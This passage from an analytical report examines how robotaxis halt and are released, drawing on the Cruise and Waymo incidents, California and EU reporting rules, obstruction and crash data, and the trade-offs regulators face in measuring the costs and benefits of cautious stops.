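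AustriaTech's *Procedure after a critical situation with an automated vehicle* (2025), which covers road tests in Austria, puts securing the scene before transferring the vehicle. The European Commission's 2026 rules for automated parking include a useful test in which the tester places an object near the parked car to represent the smallest road user the system can detect, and the car must not start its trip. A similar test after a staged collision, with a dummy partly under the car, would directly check for the Cruise failure.

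Staying put is also risky, since the car may block a lane. If the chance of another crash is 1 in a million per minute, a ten-minute wait adds a risk of 1 in 100,000. But if even one pedestrian collision in 1,000 leaves someone under the car, moving without looking is about 100 times as likely to cause harm as waiting. So waiting is clearly right after a pedestrian collision, even in a considerably more dangerous lane.

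Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars in November 2023 and changed it so that a car in the same situation would remain stationary.

### The Waymo agent who missed the school bus signals

In the NTSB's case from Austin, Texas, a human remote agent wrongly answered "No" to a Waymo car's prompt about a school bus with active signals, and the car passed the bus. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus showing its red signals, because children may be crossing the road.

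This release would have satisfied a rule that requires only human interaction. The car had flagged the right problem, but the check of the surroundings failed because one person's mistaken answer was enough to override the flag.

The question also combined two facts, so "no" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. With separate questions, the software could compare each answer with its own observations. If the software was confident that the vehicle was a school bus and the agent said it was not, that would be a reason to keep waiting.

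A second agent could check every "No" answer, since a "Yes" keeps the car where it is. If cars sent 1,000 such questions, 100 of them about buses with active signals, and agents missed 1 per cent of those, one car would pass a bus illegally. Checking the 901 "No" answers for ten seconds each would delay cars by about two and a half hours in total, and would prevent nearly all such errors if the agents' mistakes were independent. That delay seems justified where children may be crossing. But if the signals were hidden in the picture, both agents would probably miss them, and the car would need a better view or have to wait for the bus to leave.

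| | Cruise in San Francisco | Waymo in Austin |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what released the car | Its own software | A remote agent |
| Mistaken belief | The car had been in a side impact | There was no school bus with active signals |
| Check most likely to have caught it | Looking for a person around and under the car | An independent second look at the bus |

The two errors also spread differently. Every car with that software had the Cruise fault and could have repeated it, but one update could correct them all. An agent's mistake affects one car at a time, but another agent can make it again the next day. Having a person check the Cruise restart would have helped only if that person had seen the side camera's picture and had time to study it. In Austin, leaving the decision to the software would have helped only if the software waited when uncertain.

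### Recording the release

Investigators need to know who or what allowed a stopped car to move again, and on what information. EU law requires the automated driving system to record requests to a remote operator, the operator's inputs, the start of a minimal risk manoeuvre and the moment the car reaches the minimal risk condition. Each entry has a position and a time accurate to one second. In Switzerland, the recorder must also log interactions between the automation and the driver or operator, according to the federal roads office, ASTRA.

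The EU list has no separate entry for leaving the minimal risk condition. If an operator ends the hold, the time of the operator's input is a good estimate of when it ended. If the car releases itself after self-checks, investigators may have to infer the time from other entries, such as reactivation of the system.

The required entries also do not include what the agent saw on screen. After an error like the one in Austin, they would show that the agent answered "No" and when, but not whether the bus's signals were visible. A company that kept a few seconds of video with each answer could tell whether to retrain the agent, move a camera or rewrite the question.

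## Measuring what halts save and what they cost

The records that help investigators reconstruct one restart can also be combined across thousands of halts to judge a company's overall policy. This requires several measures, because improving one can worsen another. For example, a company could reduce its halts per mile by letting its cars drive into situations their software cannot interpret.

### Which measures exist

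Two California agencies collect much of the relevant data. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) requires robotaxi companies to report stops every quarter. For stops of 30 seconds or more, companies report fleet-wide figures, including the average and median time to resolution and the percentage that ended in manual removal. They report each stop of two minutes or more separately, with its start and end times, coordinates, and whether the car blocked a traffic lane, a junction, public transport or emergency crews.

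The reported duration is measured from when the car comes to rest, even if it stopped for a routine reason. If a car waits 60 seconds at a red light and then 70 seconds for an operator's answer, the company reports a 130-second stop, although the hold lasted 70 seconds. The 30-second cut-off also raises the reported median by excluding shorter stops. If operators end four out of five holds within 30 seconds, the median describes only the slowest fifth.

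The state's other agency, the California DMV, sets a second requirement in its *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). Companies with deployed driverless fleets had to submit their first quarterly reports on immobilised vehicles and miles travelled by 30 September 2026. These figures can be used to calculate the number of immobilised vehicles per mile. The department has also dropped an older measure, the "disengagement", which counted every time a test car left automated mode. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the count included precautionary interventions and offered little insight into safety.

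| Measure | Who collects it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Halts per mile or hour | Both California agencies | Short halts |
| Median hold time | Public Utilities Commission | Stops under 30 seconds |
| 95th-percentile hold time | Neither agency directly | Analysts could calculate it only for stops of two minutes or more |
| Share needing an on-site crew | Public Utilities Commission | Companies may claim confidentiality |
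| Lane-minutes blocked | Neither agency directly | Analysts would have to add up the stops in traffic lanes |
| Emergency responses delayed | City dispatchers, and the Commission in part | Crews often have no time to record them |
| Crashes involving a stopped vehicle | NHTSA | The total includes waits at red lights |
| Harm avoided by halting | Neither agency | Someone has to estimate what would have happened otherwise |

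The public sees only part of this. Platform Aeronaut's *Reported vehicle IDs*, an unofficial tracker, notes that companies' filings may have single fields or whole tables of numbers blacked out while the Commission reviews confidentiality claims. SFMTA wants the Commission to reject such claims for stops on public roads.

### Why availability hides the worst holds

Suppose a robotaxi halts once in 20 hours of driving and an operator clears each halt in one minute. Its availability is

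1,200 ÷ (1,200 + 1) = 99.92 per cent.

If one halt in 50 needs a crew, who take 40 minutes, the average hold rises to (49 × 1 + 40) ÷ 50, or 1.78 minutes, and availability falls to 99.85 per cent. Crew recoveries account for 40 of every 89 minutes held, or about 45 per cent.

| Halts that need a 40-minute recovery | Average hold | Availability | Share of held time due to recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
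| None | 1 min | 99.92% | 0% |
| 1 in 50 | 1.78 min | 99.85% | 45% |
| 1 in 25 | 2.56 min | 99.79% | 63% |
| 1 in 10 | 4.9 min | 99.59% | 82% |

In the second and third rows, the median hold and the 95th-percentile hold are both one minute, because fewer than 5 per cent of halts need a crew. A company could publish both figures without revealing anything about its recoveries. To show their effect, it would also have to publish the 99th percentile or the total time held.

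Other road users notice the recoveries even more. Suppose a halted car completely blocks a one-lane street where five vehicles arrive each minute, and 25 a minute can pass once it moves. The total delay to those vehicles is

½ × arrivals per minute × (minutes blocked)² × 25 ÷ (25 − 5).

A one-minute block delays other drivers by a total of about three vehicle-minutes, and a 40-minute block delays them by 5,000, or 1,600 times as much. In a fleet with 490 one-minute holds and ten 40-minute recoveries a day, the recoveries would cause 97 per cent of the delay to others. Some drivers would turn round or find another street, so the true figure would be lower. But the total delay would still grow faster than the length of the hold, which is a reason to count long holds in traffic lanes separately.

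A robotaxi company has little commercial reason to care about a loss of 0.15 per cent. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, an unofficial compilation of Waymo's filings, lists 3.9 million requested trips in the last quarter of 2025, of which Waymo fulfilled 95.5 per cent. The unfulfilled 4.5 per cent is about 30 times the share of time lost to halts in the example. A company that wants to serve more passengers will probably try to add cars before it tries to speed up its recovery crews.

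### Obstruction on city streets

San Francisco's agencies stepped up their reporting of stalled driverless taxis in 2023. Tandon and colleagues summarise city documents describing repeated unplanned stops in traffic lanes that blocked buses, trams and other vehicles. Officials also told the state that year that cars had blocked fire stations or entered emergency scenes, and that crews had to take complicated steps before they could move one. The city's transport agencies supported the Commission staff's proposal for more detailed reporting because it reflected events on their streets (SFMTA and SFCTA's *Joint Opening Comments SFMTA SFCTA Ruling on Development of New Data Standards* (2023)).

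These reports show that obstruction happened and what form it took, but not whether the cars were getting worse. According to the California Public Utilities Commission, driverless passenger mileage in the state rose from just over 138,000 miles in one quarter to more than 672,000 in the summer of 2023. Even at a constant rate per mile, incidents would have grown almost fivefold.

In its filing on the December 2025 blackout, San Francisco explains how it made such a count. SFMTA identified 42 incidents that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It drew them from 311 and 911 calls, fire department leaders and transit operators, and left out complaints without a specific location. Multiple calls about the same car counted as one incident. Seven of the 42 involved cars blocking public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

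Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more over nearly the same hours, so the city located about one incident for every 38 long stops. Either most of the stops didn't bother anyone enough to call, or people were delayed and didn't report it. The locations and durations in Waymo's confidential reports could show which explanation is right.

The survey by Tandon and colleagues is broader, with 11 entries from 2022 to 2026. Five come from one hearing in the California legislature, and the others from news reports and public documents. One entry concerns a food delivery robot that got in the way of a fire engine, and at least two describe cars that kept moving when they should have stopped. The table is useful as a catalogue of failures. Tandon and colleagues say the sample is small because reporting is inconsistent. They hope it is representative, but newsworthy cases rarely are.

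In the months before March 2026, police officers or firefighters moved stuck Waymo cars in at least six emergencies, according to a summary in Italian by Blasting News (2026). In August 2025, a car on the I-280 freeway in Redwood City could not get past traffic slowed by a fire, even with remote assistance. A highway patrol officer drove it to a car park about 30 minutes after the call. Waymo declined to say how often this happens.

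Such a removal involves more than a minute at the wheel. According to SFMTA, a firefighter may first try to direct the car with hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external microphone. The company may release control and let the firefighter drive only if it can't reposition the car remotely. Meanwhile, the crew has another emergency to attend to.

The six known removals can't establish a reliable rate because they are only the ones reporters heard about. At more than four million miles a week, Waymo's cars would cover about 100 million miles in half a year, which gives one known removal per 17 million miles. The true rate must be higher, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

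### Crashes around stopped cars

Crash reports are more complete because US companies must file them with NHTSA. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) counts 186 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County between January and early October 2026. The Waymo was stopped in 82 of them (44 per cent). That is an upper limit for crashes into halted cars, since most stops in city traffic are at lights, junctions or kerbs, where a human driver would also have stopped.

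Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviews 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which someone was injured or an airbag went off. The Waymo was standing still in at least 41 of them, and 24 of those were rear-end crashes at a stop sign or traffic light. When the Waymos made mistakes, they were nearly always too cautious.

The clearest example is from October 2025, when a routing error sent a car that was not approved for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge on a wet Saturday morning. The car stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres beyond an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles joined the road and got round it. After 2 minutes and 18 seconds, a fifth, an SUV, collided with a pickup truck in the next lane while trying to pass the stopped car. The truck broke through a railing and fell more than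 15 feet (about 4.6 metres) onto the road below. Two of its passengers complained of back pain.

Nothing hit the Waymo, so a count of vehicles that hit a halted car would miss this crash. The stop was also only 18 seconds over the two-minute threshold for an individual report to the Public Utilities Commission. That threshold is sensible on a side street, but on a freeway a stopped car can cause a crash in less time.

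Two other crashes may have followed needless braking. One car had stopped for a "potential nearby emergency vehicle" that may not have existed, and another had started to move, then stopped and switched on its hazard lights. If both count, the freeway crash brings the total to three in roughly 100 million miles, Understanding AI's estimate of the distance driven in the period. With so few crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 9 per 100 million miles.

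A hold can endanger or injure people without causing a crash. In March 2026, a Waymo in Miami reached the edge of its permitted area, stopped diagonally across a highway on-ramp and stayed there for 45 minutes until a tow truck came. Several drivers had to swerve, according to a passenger's post on Reddit. In Scottsdale, Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked, ran over his foot and then stayed on it for more than eight minutes. Unlike the Cruise robotaxi, this car stayed put, which was the wrong choice in this case.

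### When cars fail to halt

Nobody could have predicted Waymo's most serious regulatory problem in 2026 from a count of halts and their costs. California barred its driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, after three entered an active construction closure on US 101 and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on I-280. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June over similar failures. The company pointed out that the US 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

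In each case the car should have slowed, stopped or turned away earlier. Counts of crashes and halts do not include these failures, and a company praised for a falling halt rate might make its cars even less likely to stop when they should. Regulators therefore also need to count the times a car drove on when it should not have. Police notices of violations, which California introduced in July 2026, could supply part of that count.

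Too little caution can also reduce service more than too much does. Waymo responded to the ban by suspending driverless freeway trips in all five areas where it offered them, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

### What crash comparisons leave open

The main evidence for the benefits compares whole fleets with human drivers. In Phoenix, Waymo's cars had 0.58 injury crashes per million miles up to December 2025, while the company estimates that an average human driver there would have had 1.98 (*Data* (2026)). Over 68.6 million miles, those rates amount to about 40 crashes for Waymo and 136 for human drivers. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the rates were 0.01 and 0.10, or about one crash compared with an expected seven. Across all its cities, Waymo estimates that its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human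 drivers.

Waymo calculated these figures itself, and experts quoted by the Los Angeles Times caution that the data come from limited operating conditions. Still, the injury-crash difference is large, and the 78 crashes that Understanding AI reviewed look consistent with it. Waymo's cars are very probably safer than average drivers where they operate.

The comparison doesn't show how much of that comes from halting, because a robotaxi is also never drunk or distracted by a phone, and its sensors cover every direction at once. Isolating the effect of halting would require comparing cars that differ only in their halting policy.

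A rough calculation suggests that halting could account for either a small or a substantial share of the Phoenix difference of 1.40 injury crashes per million miles. A car that averages 15 mph and halts once in 20 hours halts about 3,300 times per million miles. If one halt in 100,000 prevents an injury crash, halting accounts for 0.03 of the 1.40, or about 2 per cent, but if one in 10,000 does, it accounts for about 24 per cent. The published rates are consistent with either assumption, so a company can't cite its safety record as proof that its cars halt for good reasons.

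The comparison also leaves out harm that halts cause without a crash. If a stopped car delays an ambulance, the car's crash rate stays the same, whatever happens to the patient.

### The price of caution in the air

The drawbacks of caution in aircraft are nuisance alerts (warnings without a real hazard), go-arounds (abandoned landings followed by another attempt) and diversions to another airport. In Michalski and Drozdowski's radar data, collision-avoidance advisories to level off occurred about once per 12,000 flight hours, and many were probably avoidable. Even if all of them were unnecessary, most crews would rarely see one.

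Rare but long interruptions matter in the air too. Suppose an automatic landing system needlessly orders a go-around in one landing out of 1,000, adding 15 minutes, and a diversion in one out of 10,000, adding three hours. Go-arounds then add an average of 0.9 seconds per flight and diversions 1.1 seconds, although go-arounds are ten times as common.

An aircraft that goes around also needs a second landing slot. At an airport that handles 40 landings an hour, each slot lasts 90 seconds. If 20 aircraft are queuing behind, they lose a total of 30 minutes, twice the delay to the aircraft that went around. Counting only that aircraft's delay would miss most of the total, as it would for a taxi that blocks a street. But an aircraft that abandons an instrument approach has a published path to follow, and controllers plan for this, while city streets have no space set aside for robotaxis that abandon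 a manoeuvre.

### A safety success or an obstruction?

Developers argue that a cautious stop shows the system is working as intended. When California proposed to collect data on every minimal risk condition, Cruise, Waymo and Zoox objected that state rules require cars to have this function and that many such stops indicate no problem. They wanted to report only stops after which staff had to retrieve the car. According to the California Public Utilities Commission, their industry association argued that the data had no relevance to safety.

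San Francisco disagreed and suggested that even reports of every request for remote assistance could be useful. The Commission settled on reporting only longer stops that need outside help. It reasoned that longer stops were more likely to be disruptive or hazardous, and that reporting every minor stop would burden everyone.

Companies reasonably argue that if regulators treat every stop as a failure, developers will make cars that stop less. November's freeway ban is an example of what can result. Waymo's reported blackout total also includes stops in ordinary congestion, so it overstates how much the cars obstructed traffic.

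But the industry association's argument is hard to defend. The truck fell off US 101 because a car had stopped in the wrong place. Tandon and colleagues are right that a stop can reduce the risk to the car while increasing it for other people, who did not choose to take a driverless taxi.

The two sides also disagree about who should move stopped cars. At a hearing in March 2026, Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads San Francisco's emergency management department, complained that police officers and firefighters were becoming "default roadside assistance" for robotaxis. Waymo replied that emergency workers had asked for a way to move its cars and that it did not want this to become the normal solution (Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*). Both statements can be true, since a firefighter whose engine is blocked benefits from being able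 to move the car but would be better off if it were not there.

### Data that could settle the dispute

The delays that halts cause are easier to measure than the harm they prevent. If the Commission released the duration and position of each long stop, and the DMV released the miles driven, anyone could calculate lane-minutes blocked per million miles. The mileage would have to be split by road type, because a rate that mixes freeways with side streets means little. Matching the stops with dispatch records would show how many emergency vehicles they delayed, and by how long, without relying on busy crews to record the delays.

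Cities would also need the same figures for human drivers. Taxis and delivery vans block lanes every day, and cars break down on freeways. If driverless taxis blocked lanes for fewer minutes per million miles than taxis with human drivers, the complaint about them would be much weaker, though a human driver can usually move when a siren approaches.

To estimate the harm avoided, a company could replay its recorded halts in a simulator, letting the car drive on through the recorded traffic and checking whether it hits anything. Aviation researchers use a similar comparison, the risk ratio, for systems that keep aircraft apart. If driving on would have led to three crashes across 10,000 recorded halts, and the halts themselves caused one, the ratio is one third and the policy is worth having. Any obstacle that the sensors missed on the street will also be missing from the replay, so somebody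 independent should check a sample against the raw video.

A road trial could detect a change in the number of halts far more easily than a change in injury crashes. Suppose a company randomly gave half of its cars a lower confidence threshold that halved their halts. If the cars had been halting once per 300 miles, fewer than 15,000 miles in each group would normally be enough to detect the change. But if one halt in 100,000 prevents an injury crash, a trial would need about 8.4 billion miles in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect on those crashes. That is the figure even for a comparison between cars that halt and cars that never do, and no regulator would allow cars that never halt on the road. Waymo's driverless miles so far total 271.3 million, according to TechRadar's *Waymo pulls robotaxis from US highways*.

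Regulators will therefore have to decide with good data on obstruction but only modelled data on crashes avoided. SFCTA's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* proposes that a company move through five stages, from tests with a safety driver to full commercial service, and advance only if it meets standards for collisions, unplanned stops, retrievals and obstruction of emergency crews. Limits on long stops in traffic lanes would suit this approach better than limits on halts in general, because a company could meet them by stopping in better places and clearing its cars faster.
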